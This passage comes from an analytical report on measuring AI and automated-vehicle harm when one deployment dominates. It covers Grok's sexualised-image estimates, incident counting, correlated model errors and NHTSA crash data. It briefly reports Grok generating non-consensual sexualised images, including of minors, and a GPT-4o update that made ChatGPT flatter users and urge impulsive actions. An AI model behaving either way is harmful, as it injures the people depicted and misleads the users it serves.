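Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find images of women and one to judge whether these were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that there were at least 1.8 million such images in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had an AI tool classify a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and estimated a total of about 3 million. Two other studies estimated only the share. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the first days of the episode, and Oh calculated a share for Grok's images overall.

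| Estimate | Days covered | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
| Oh | 5–6 January | sexualised images | 85% |

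Sampling error explains almost none of this spread. In the Center's sample, 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A sample that large has a margin of error of less than one percentage point (about 30,000 images in 3 million). The definitions matter far more. Bouchaud adds that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire presented as women. That is roughly 43 percent of all images, close to Conger and colleagues' 41 percent.

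The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. The Center extrapolated these to about 23,000, but allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classifier errors would widen that range.

None of these figures measures consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center did not look at users' prompts, so it could not tell an altered photo of a real person from an image of an invented one. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all 3 million as non-consensual, in a summary labeled "AI generated". Grok's lead doesn't depend on this error. If only a tenth of the 3 million images were non-consensual, Grok would still have made almost three times as many as five sites would make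 in 11 days at 79 an hour each.

The number of people harmed is also unknown. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, Grok's 1.8 million images would depict about 160,000 women, but the number could be far lower if users repeatedly made images of the same celebrities.

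### Three million images and one incident

The AI Incident Database records almost the whole episode as a single entry. *Incident 1329* gathers 29 press reports, from the first complaints to the lawsuits and government investigations. The database lists a later case separately only if its causes, harms or AI system differ, and otherwise treats it as a variant of the first. It has a second incident, with one report, for images of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, but one of the 29 reports is also about those images.

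The OECD's monitor has at least nine entries on the episode, from *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* on 2 January 2026 to *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* on 10 February. *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) covers a Reuters test of the new safeguards, and another entry covers the European Union's investigation. The same events therefore count as at least nine incidents in the OECD's monitor and one or two in the other source. Neither count depends on how many images Grok made, and the OECD's depends partly on how many separate news stories followed.

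Removing Grok from Oh's hourly figures cuts the total by at least 94 percent, but removing Incident 1329 from a database of at least 1,200 incidents cuts the count by less than 0.1 percent. A leave-one-out check on incident counts would therefore miss the most concentrated case in this field.

Incident counts can give the wrong trend. Suppose a country records 100 deepfake incidents in one year, each with a single image. The next year it records 90, of which 89 have a single image and one has 3 million. The incident count falls by 10 percent while the number of images rises about 30,000-fold.

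Grouping cases makes sense, because if every image had its own entry, almost all of the database would be about Grok. A count of incidents is useful for measuring how many different things have gone wrong, but to judge the burden on victims, a regulator also needs the number of outputs or people affected. The statistics on the page for Incident 1329 give neither, though they include the date and the number of press reports. Even an order-of-magnitude estimate for each incident would help.

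### Telling a reporting artefact from real concentration

When one contributor dominates a count, a few checks help to show whether it causes most of the harm or only reports more.

- Find out what one report records. Amazon's recorded a match in training data, while each item in the Grok counts was an image that the chatbot had published.
- See whether detection changed when the numbers jumped. Amazon's AI unit went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 in the first half of 2025, after it had set up a new scanning channel.
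- Compare companies that do the same work. Google and OpenAI also scan training data and report what they find, but NCMEC saw "glaring differences" between Amazon and its peers.
- Review a small random sample by hand. At a confirmation rate of 0.4 percent, 100 of Amazon's reports would have contained no confirmed abuse material two times out of three. NCMEC couldn't do this without the files, but Amazon could.
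- Look for a count by someone else. Several outside groups measured Grok's output from public posts, using different samples, and all found sexualised images in very large numbers.
- Watch what happens when the contributor stops. Grok posted far fewer images after X limited the feature to paying users, although its separate app went on making them in private. When Amazon retracted a million reports, the count fell but no child was any safer.

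xAI's own reports to NCMEC are a harder case. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, told Grassley that the company had filed more than 127,000 reports by 22 April 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Grok's image features may have attracted more abuse. But xAI had also rebuilt its reporting software and, by 10 January, had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users, and Fernández does not say whether the 127,000 includes any of these. Subtracting one report for each of those users still leaves a daily rate 2.4 times that of 2025. The count alone can't show whether abuse rose or detection improved.

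## Separating one deployment's failures from failures shared by many

Removing the largest deployment from a total shows how much of the harm came from it, but not whether the other deployments failed for the same reason. When two chatbots become more harmful in the same month, their operators may have made unrelated mistakes, or both products may run on a model with a new flaw. If the flaw is in the model, fixing only the larger chatbot leaves every other product that runs on that model dangerous.

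### How much a small correlation matters

The formula σh assumes that shocks to different deployments are uncorrelated. If every pair of deployments instead has the same correlation ρ (rho), and each deployment's volatility is still σ, then each pair adds 2ρσ² times the product of its two shares to the aggregate variance. Because the shares add up to 1, their squares plus twice their pairwise products also add up to 1. The squares add up to h², so the doubled products add up to 1−h². The variance of the aggregate is therefore σ²[h² + ρ(1−h²)], or σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)h²].

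Adding deployments to a market doesn't reduce ρ, the correlation between them, so the aggregate's standard deviation can't fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single deployment. Correlation between users similarly limits how steady a single large deployment's average can become.

Correlation and concentration contribute equally when the correlation ρ equals h²/(1+h²). At an h of 12 percent, Gabaix's median for a million firms under Zipf's law, that correlation is 1.4 percent. It is 0.1 percent for a thousand equal deployments and 45 percent for the country where one giant holds 90 percent of use. The table shows the aggregate's yearly volatility if each deployment's volatility is 20 percent.

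| Market | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.014 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand equal deployments | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| h of 12 percent | 2.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| One giant with 90 percent of use | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 18.8% |

So ignoring correlation between failures hardly matters when one very large deployment dominates the total, but it can badly mislead a regulator who has counted a thousand similar deployments and expects a steady average.

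Gabaix found small correlations among the 100 largest American firms, ranging from 0.023 for growth in sales per employee to 0.073 for growth in sales. At an h of 12 percent, these would make the correlation term 1.6 to 5.5 times as large as the concentration term. With the actual American figures, the correlation term would be roughly 0.7 to 2.4 times as large. The actual h was only 5.3 percent, but the top 100 firms' sales averaged just 29 percent of GDP, which limits how much their correlations can affect the total.

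Correlated growth among firms doesn't prove that it has a common cause. Gabaix describes a model he built with Carvalho in which every shock hits a single firm, but firms buy from and sell to each other. More than 90 percent of the variance in output then looks like firms moving together. Something similar could happen with AI if people found a way to misuse the largest chatbot and then tried it on smaller ones. Harm rates would rise together even though the trouble started in one deployment.

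### One fault, many users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to all the applications that depend on it. It adds that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. So a misuse technique that works on one company's model may work on others.

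In April 2025, a single update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, changed how the chatbot behaved toward all its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the chatbot became *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had been adjusting the chatbot's default personality.

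The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

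The change reached every user, but it came from one company, so it was an idiosyncratic shock for the market as a whole. OpenAI published no count of harms, so the change's effect on any harm rate is unknown. Because the change was brief, averaging over a month or a year would have hidden much of its effect. If ChatGPT's harm rate had doubled for four days, the rate for a 30-day month would have risen by 13 percent and the rate for the year by 1 percent.

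A shared fault doesn't always affect products that run on the same model equally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 16 percent of requests at the worst hour, but the share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Two other bugs that overlapped with it didn't affect these outside platforms.

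A product can also get worse while its underlying model stays the same. In March and April 2026, three separate changes damaged Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the service through which other companies use its models directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline. Both Anthropic episodes concern the quality of answers, not harm, but a harmful fault could spread or stay contained in the same ways.

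### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Products built on different models can also fail together, which reduces the diversification a market gets from having many models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice tests. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Part of the excess is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

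Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several leading companies may therefore give less protection against shared failures than a buyer would expect from the number of companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent when firms ranked them at random. That comparison exaggerates the role of shared errors, because 20 competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

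*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a more direct measure. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With nine equal shares, the correlated-shock formula gives an effective number of 2.2 models, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single model.

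Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven models make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A single model's remaining trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about one half between models. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while having the same provider made no significant difference. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so these pairwise comparisons are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

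Ross and colleagues then let the models trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. When all the AI traders also read commentary that falsely called the asset overvalued, the pricing error grew with their share of the market, reaching five to seven times its baseline. The simulations show the danger of a shared source of misinformation, but because each used copies of one model, they can't show how much a mix of models would have reduced that danger.

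*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation, but it is the least informative. Three companies' models forecast 568 yes-or-no events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For each event, the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, and this alone makes the errors similar. If half the events happened and the models' forecasts varied independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

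A broader objection is that if all models pass easy questions and fail hard ones, their errors will coincide even if the models have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

The same paper also shows how this adjustment can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation, although these models probably have much in common, because the calculation treated whatever the models got wrong as difficult. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. Kohli avoided part of this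 problem by judging difficulty from disagreement among people. Shuffling errors among items of similar difficulty left an average correlation of only 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the 0.39, though some items may still be easy for people and hard for every model.

It makes sense for a regulator to ask whether a task is simply hard when deciding if switching to another company's model would help with it. The answer doesn't matter for predicting swings in an aggregate harm rate. If every chatbot handles a certain kind of crisis badly and such crises become more common, all the harm rates rise, and the total is the same whether the chatbots fail because they were trained similarly or because the problem is hard.

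These correlations measure whether models fail on the same items. They can't serve as ρ in the variance formula, because ρ measures whether harm rates rise and fall in the same months. Two chatbots could fail on the same question in every thousand, but if users ask it equally often each month, neither chatbot's harm rate changes. Both rates would rise together if the question suddenly became popular, for example because a misuse technique had spread. The studies therefore make a substantial ρ plausible for some kinds of harm, but they don't estimate it.

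### Counting models instead of products

A defender of the granular view can reply that products fail together because they are parts of one large unit, the underlying model. Grouping deployments by model would then make the shocks independent again, and σh would work with each model's share in place of each deployment's. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) suggests a similar approach in economics. When small clusters of units have correlated shocks, it recommends either merging each cluster into one unit or estimating the correlations within it.

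The invented market below has six products and two models. All six products start with the same harm rate, so each product's share of harm equals its share of use.

| Product | Model | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | A | 30% |
| Companion app | A | 20% |
| Tutoring app | A | 10% |
| Search assistant | B | 20% |
| Coding agent | B | 15% |
| Customer-service agent | B | 5% |

Counting by product gives an h of 0.45 and an effective number of 4.9. Counting by model gives shares of 60 and 40 percent, an h of 0.72 and an effective number of 1.9. Two correlations determine which h predicts the aggregate's swings, one between products on the same model and one between products on different models. The variance of the aggregate is σ² times the sum of three terms: 0.205 from the products' squared shares, 0.315 times the same-model correlation, and 0.48 times the different-model correlation.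 The following results assume a volatility of 20 percent.

| Same-model correlation | Different-model correlation | Swing of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 14.4% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 14.9% |

Regrouping by model predicts a swing of 14.4 percent in every row. This is exactly right only when products on the same model are perfectly correlated and the two models are independent. It overstates the swing if the products also have failures of their own, as Claude Code did, and understates it if the two models share weaknesses. In the last row, these two errors almost cancel, so the prediction is nearly right. A good match between predicted and actual swings therefore wouldn't prove that the model is the right unit.

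The reply therefore works for faulty updates and bugs that start in a model and reach every product that runs on it. It works less well for shared weaknesses, because a common developer mattered little in the results of Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues. One could keep merging until all correlated models form a single unit, but if that unit is the whole industry, h is 1 by definition. The claim that large units drive the aggregate would then be true of any market, so the regulator could learn nothing from it.

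### Comparing two averages of the same rates

A regulator can also use the harm rates themselves to look for the source of a change. Gabaix's method measures large-firm shocks each year by taking each firm's growth minus the unweighted average, weighting the difference by the firm's size, and adding up the results. He calls this sum the *granular residual*. In his example, one firm produces half of output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. Output rises by 3 percent, with the big firm growing by 6 percent and the small ones by about zero on average. If a common cause had raised every firm's growth by 3 percent, the small firms would have needed separate setbacks averaging −3 percent. That is almost impossible for so many independent firms, so the big firm must have caused the rise.

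When the sizes are shares that add up to 1, the granular residual equals the size-weighted average minus the equal-weighted average. This gap is the simplest of Gabaix and Koijen's *granular instrumental variables*. A common cause that affects every unit equally raises both averages by the same amount, so it cancels out. The gap therefore reflects the units' own shocks, each weighted by the unit's share minus 1/N, where N is the number of units.

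The next table applies this to one large deployment with half of all use and five small ones with a tenth each. Every deployment starts at 10 harmful events per million conversations, and in each case the aggregate harm rate rises to 13.

| Harm rate per million | Large deployment fails alone | Shared failure, equal response | Shared failure, large deployment responds twice as strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
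| Large deployment | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| Each small deployment | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Average weighted by use | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Plain average | 11 | 13 | 12.3 |
| Gap | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |

When the large deployment fails alone, the gap is 2. Its share exceeds an equal share of one sixth by one third, so dividing 2 by 1/3 gives its own increase of 6. When all six deployments respond equally to a shared failure, the gap is zero. A regulator who saw only the aggregate harm rate couldn't tell these cases apart.

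The method works only when deployments differ in size, because otherwise the two averages are identical and the gap is always zero. If shocks are independent and every deployment has the same volatility σ, the gap's standard deviation is σ√(h²−1/N). For the six deployments, it is 7 percent when volatility is 20 percent.

Gabaix and Koijen use the gap as an *instrument*, a variable that shifts a supposed cause without otherwise affecting the outcome. Their main example is a market such as oil, where demand affects the price and the price affects demand. Similarly, press coverage of AI harm may prompt people to report more incidents, and more reports may prompt more coverage. If reports about a large deployment surge for reasons specific to it, a regulator can see how much coverage rises and whether reports about other deployments rise too. Suppose that when the gap in report growth is 10 points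 above normal, coverage is 5 percent higher and reports about the average deployment are 2 percent higher. If the deployments are about equally volatile, dividing 2 by 5 shows that 1 percent more coverage brings 0.4 percent more reports.

### When a large deployment reacts more strongly

In the last column of the table, every increase comes from a shared failure, but the gap is 0.7 instead of zero. Dividing the gap by 1/3 wrongly attributes an increase of 2 to the large deployment alone, which would be a third of the aggregate rise. A single month's rates can't reveal this error, because they are equally consistent with one shared failure that affects the large deployment twice as strongly and with a shared rise of 2 everywhere plus a separate rise of 2 at the large deployment.

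*Inferential Theory for Granular Instrumental Variables in High Dimensions* (2022) gives a formula for the gap when units respond unequally to a common shock. The gap then contains the units' own shocks plus the common shock multiplied by their size-weighted average response minus their equal-weighted average response. Unequal responses cause no problem if they are unrelated to size. With AI they may well be related, since a popular chatbot attracts more people trying to misuse it, while a large company may also have more staff to block them. The 1974 oil shock distorted Gabaix's figure for General Motors in the same way.

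A response to a shared problem counts as a common effect only if it was predictable. Gabaix and Koijen treat an unexpected change in how a unit responds as that unit's own shock. For example, if a misuse technique works on every chatbot and one company takes unusually long to block it, the extra harm from the delay is specific to that company.

They suggest four precautions:

- Estimate each unit's usual response to common causes from its past behaviour, and remove that part before computing the gap. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, warns that little is known about how estimating these responses affects the results.
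- Look up the ten or so largest apparent shocks and check that each had a cause of its own. The GPT-4o update would pass, because OpenAI gave the dates and traced the problem to its own training.
- Drop dates on which a large shock to one unit coincided with an unusual event that affected everyone.
- Repeat the analysis separately for two types of unit, for example chatbots and coding agents. If the estimates differ significantly, the assumed responses may be wrong, or the two types may really behave differently.

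### The data this would take

A regulator who wanted to apply the method to AI would need the following for each deployment:

- A harm rate for every month, with the same definition of harm and the same unit of use everywhere. A change in one company's detector would otherwise look like a shock to its deployment.
- Its share of use or harm in the month before each change. Shares from the same month would already reflect users who had left because of the failure.
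- Enough harmful events to measure the rate, including at small deployments. If each small deployment in the example had only four events a month, chance alone would give the gap a standard deviation of about 11 percent, more than the 7 percent from real changes.
- The model and version it ran on, with the dates of updates and of changes to filters or standing instructions. The regulator could then compare products on one model with products on another, and separate a fault in the model from a fault in one product.
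- A history long enough to estimate its usual response to common causes. Even the variance of the gap, the simplest quantity involved, would have a standard error of nearly 30 percent after 24 months.

The regulator would also need a dated list of events that could affect many deployments at once, such as the spread of a new misuse technique or a wave of press coverage. Each company holds most of the data on its own deployments, but no single company can compute the plain average across the market.

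## Keeping track of deployments that grow, launch and change

Every calculation so far needs each deployment's share of use or harm, and in AI these shares can go out of date within months. Gabaix could treat a firm's share of sales as fixed for a year because growth among large American firms varies by only about 12 percent. A firm with 2.5 percent of the economy that outgrows the rest by 12 percent ends the year with 2.8 percent. In contrast, Waymo's robotaxis drove about three times as many miles without a driver in 2025 as in 2024, and Grok's image output rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next.

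### When the size distribution itself moves

Standard models of firm growth assume so many firms that their gains and losses cancel, which keeps the distribution of sizes constant. Carvalho and Grassi dropped this assumption. In their model, a finite number of firms grow or shrink at random, unprofitable firms close and new ones enter. Sizes tend toward a power law but keep moving around it, because nothing cancels a lucky or unlucky run at one of the largest firms. Shocks to single firms alone produce swings in output 26 percent as large as the actual ones. (If this is a ratio of standard deviations, it corresponds to about 7 percent of the variance.)

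For anyone tracking a harm rate, their main addition to Gabaix is that σh changes over time. Swings are larger when firm sizes are more unequal, both in the model and in real data. In the model, swings also last longer when large firms hold more of the economy. An h from two years ago may therefore predict the wrong swings even if every deployment is as volatile as before. Their model still has a long-run distribution that firm sizes return to, but an AI market whose leading products are a few years old may not have one yet.

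A fitted tail exponent also describes deployment sizes at only one point in time. If sizes follow a lognormal distribution, the local exponent at 50 times the median is 2.0 when the logarithm of size has a variance of 2, and 1.0 when the variance is 4. Random growth adds to this variance every year. Firms with 12 percent volatility would take about 140 years to go from a variance of 2 to 4, while deployments whose sizes typically change by a factor of 2.7 a year relative to one another would take two years. In those two years, a market where fluctuations across deployments average out at nearly the ordinary rate would come close to Zipf's law.

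### Changed rates or changed shares

Suppose deployment A has 10 million uses a month at 1 harm per million, and deployment B has 1 million at 10 per million. Together they cause 20 harms in 11 million uses, or 1.8 per million. If B then grows tenfold and both rates stay the same, they cause 110 harms in 20 million uses. The overall rate has tripled to 5.5 per million, although neither deployment has become more dangerous.

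An analyst can see why an aggregate rate changed by splitting the change into two parts that sum exactly to the whole. The *within-deployment* part is the change in each deployment's rate times its average share of use over the two periods, summed over all deployments. The *between-deployment* part is the change in each deployment's share times its average rate over the two periods, summed the same way.

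| What happens to A and B | Harms | Aggregate per million | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1.8 | | |
| B grows tenfold | 110 | 5.5 | 0 | +3.7 |
| A grows tenfold | 110 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Both grow tenfold | 200 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B grows tenfold and its rate falls to 6 | 70 | 3.5 | −1.2 | +2.9 |

In the last row, B has become much safer, yet the aggregate nearly doubles. A regulator who kept last year's shares would calculate a fall from 1.8 to 1.5. That correctly shows that the deployments improved, but it gives B only 9 percent of the weight when B now has half of all use. The within part would be −0.4 with last year's shares and −2.0 with this year's. The table uses the average shares, which give a result between the two. When shares change this much, adding up monthly calculations is more informative than making one comparison across a year.

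If each deployment's harm rate stays fixed, the aggregate rate rises when the more harmful deployments grow faster and falls when they grow more slowly. The change equals the covariance between growth factors and harm rates divided by the average growth factor, with both weighted by initial use. In the first case, this is 6.7 divided by 1.8, or 3.7.

The aggregate can also mislead as a guide to the typical deployment. The plain average of A and B is 5.5 throughout the first four rows. The aggregate starts far below that because the larger deployment is the safer one, and reaches it when B catches up with A and size is no longer related to harm. If B grew to 100 million uses, the aggregate would be 9.2, well above the plain average. The same two products can therefore make the industry look safe or dangerous, depending on which is used more.

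A new deployment has no earlier rate, so its effect on the aggregate is its share of uses times the difference between its rate and the average rate of the other deployments. Suppose deployment C launches with 5 million uses and a rate of 4 per million, after B's growth has brought the aggregate to 5.5. C then accounts for a fifth of all uses and lowers the aggregate to 5.2, even though its harm rate is four times A's.

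Growth also changes which deployment dominates. Before B grows, A accounts for 91 percent of use and half of the harm. Afterwards, A and B have equal use and B causes 91 percent of the harm. Concentration (h) falls from 0.91 to 0.71 by use but rises from 0.71 to 0.91 by harm. At a volatility of 20 percent, the aggregate's annual swings grow from 14 to 18 percent.

### Who reports crashes of automated cars

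NHTSA's Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay alert. One company dominates each category.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurers' institute IIHS, merged 1,692 automated-driving records from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, without the system in use or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes. Waymo accounted for 488 of them and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for 141. Torque News later counted 697 Waymo reports out of 825, apparently in the file that NHTSA opened after changing its rules in June 2025.

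NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them, according to CarExpert. By mid-2026 Tesla had reported 3,763 crashes, about 85 percent of the industry's total, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*.

| Reports to NHTSA | Largest contributor | Its share | Effective number of companies |
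|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, 2021–24 | Waymo | 66% | 2.1 |
| Automated driving, after June 2025 | Waymo | 84% | 1.4 |
| Driver assistance, to May 2022 | Tesla | 70% | 1.9 |
| Driver assistance, to mid-2026 | Tesla | 85% | 1.3–1.4 |

Tesla's share partly reflects how carmakers find out about crashes. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice, and cars that transmit data (*telematics*) provide that notice automatically. In the 2022 data, 258 reports came from telematics and 139 from complaints or claims. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA about two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford collected data from its cars for internal evaluation but had not designed the system to send crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later from federal investigators.

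Nobody has published what share of crashes each carmaker detects, but differences in detection could distort the statistics substantially. If Tesla learned of 95 percent of its reportable crashes and other carmakers learned of 20 percent of theirs, Tesla would account for only 54 percent of crashes, despite its 85 percent share of reports. If the other carmakers then improved their telematics, driver assistance would look more dangerous even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

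Tesla's count is also growing. It reported 1,043 driver-assistance crashes in 2025 and 826 in the first six months of 2026, including a monthly record of 207 in May, according to ArenaEV. Without the miles driven on driver assistance, these counts don't show whether the risk per mile changed. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) reports that Tesla redacts nearly every detail of what happened. Tesla's own safety figures don't fill the gap because, as Senator Markey's office points out, they count a crash only if Tesla's system was active within five seconds before it, while the federal order uses 30 seconds.

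### The rule change of June 2025

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and made several kinds of crash unreportable. Companies previously had to report almost any physical contact involving an automated driving system. They must still report a crash if someone needs hospital treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Otherwise, they must report damage of $1,000 or less only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. This means they usually don't have to report a slow car bumping a stationary robotaxi. For driver assistance, a tow-away alone no longer triggers a report, although Electrek and AutoGuide still say it does. Tesla's record month came under these narrower rules, so the looser reporting requirements can't explain it.

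The new rules also ended most duplicate reporting. Before, General Motors and Cruise both had to report each Cruise crash. A graph of raw reports that spans June 2025 therefore reflects the change in reporting rules as well as any change in the number of crashes.

Even the older data mix different kinds of deployment. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, classified 1,437 crashes of automated cars and light trucks. The share involving a vehicle with no safety driver was 5 percent in 2021, 70 percent in 2023 and 89 percent in the first half of 2025. The average for the whole period, 72 percent, describes neither the early test fleets nor the later robotaxi services. Pooling the five years gives a larger sample, but it combines crashes from 2021 to 2024, more than a third of which involved a vehicle with a safety driver, with crashes from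 2025, when only about a tenth did.

Rates would be easier to follow than counts, but most companies don't publish mileage. IIHS asked NHTSA to require it, but the agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of safety defects and says it isn't currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still request mileage when it investigates a company, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS another chance to ask.

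Some researchers work around the gap by comparing types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this because the comparison can include every company that reports. In Wiacek's data, for example, the automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of rear-end crashes. But a company with an unusually harmless mix of crashes could still crash often.

### Waymo's miles and crash rates

Waymo is the main exception, because it voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. The figures below for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin combine Waymo's city totals with those in Teoh and colleagues and in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

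| Period | Driverless miles, approximate |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 million |
| 2024 | 40 million |
| 2025 | 121 million |
| First half of 2026 | 92 million |

Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, including miles in Atlanta. It drove more than a third of that total in the previous six months, so its lifetime average already reflects mostly recent driving.

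Teoh and colleagues counted 105 crashes of driverless cars in 2021–24 that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. In 2023, Cruise had 38 of these and Waymo had 16. Cruise stopped driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and all 47 such crashes in 2024 were Waymo's. Weighting companies in 2024 by their share of 2023 crashes would have given Cruise 70 percent of the weight after its service had stopped.

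Waymo's crashes rose from 16 to 47, but its miles more than quadrupled, so its rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. If each city counts as a separate deployment, rate changes within cities contributed −0.58 to this change, and shifts in mileage between cities, including the launch in Austin, contributed +0.01. The improvement therefore didn't come from moving to easier cities. It could still be chance, because 16 crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely.

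Over the four years, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Humans and Waymo divide their driving among the cities differently, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. At the human rate for each city and year, Waymo's miles would have produced about 205 crashes, and 64 is 69 percent fewer. Waymo therefore files most of the reports because of how much it drives, despite its low crash rate. This doesn't show that Waymo is safer than Cruise or Zoox, a smaller rival. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) stresses that nobody can know the other companies' rates without their mileage.

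Waymo's own figures, through June 2026, are similar.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

For injury crashes, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a nearly identical difference of 81 percent, but its rates were only 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo counts any alleged injury and raises the human benchmark to allow for crashes that people don't report, while the study counts only crashes that people would report. Each comparison is internally consistent, but combining rates from both distorts the result. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the study's human rate would give a reduction of 55 percent, and comparing the study's 0.28 with Waymo's benchmark would give one of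 93 percent.

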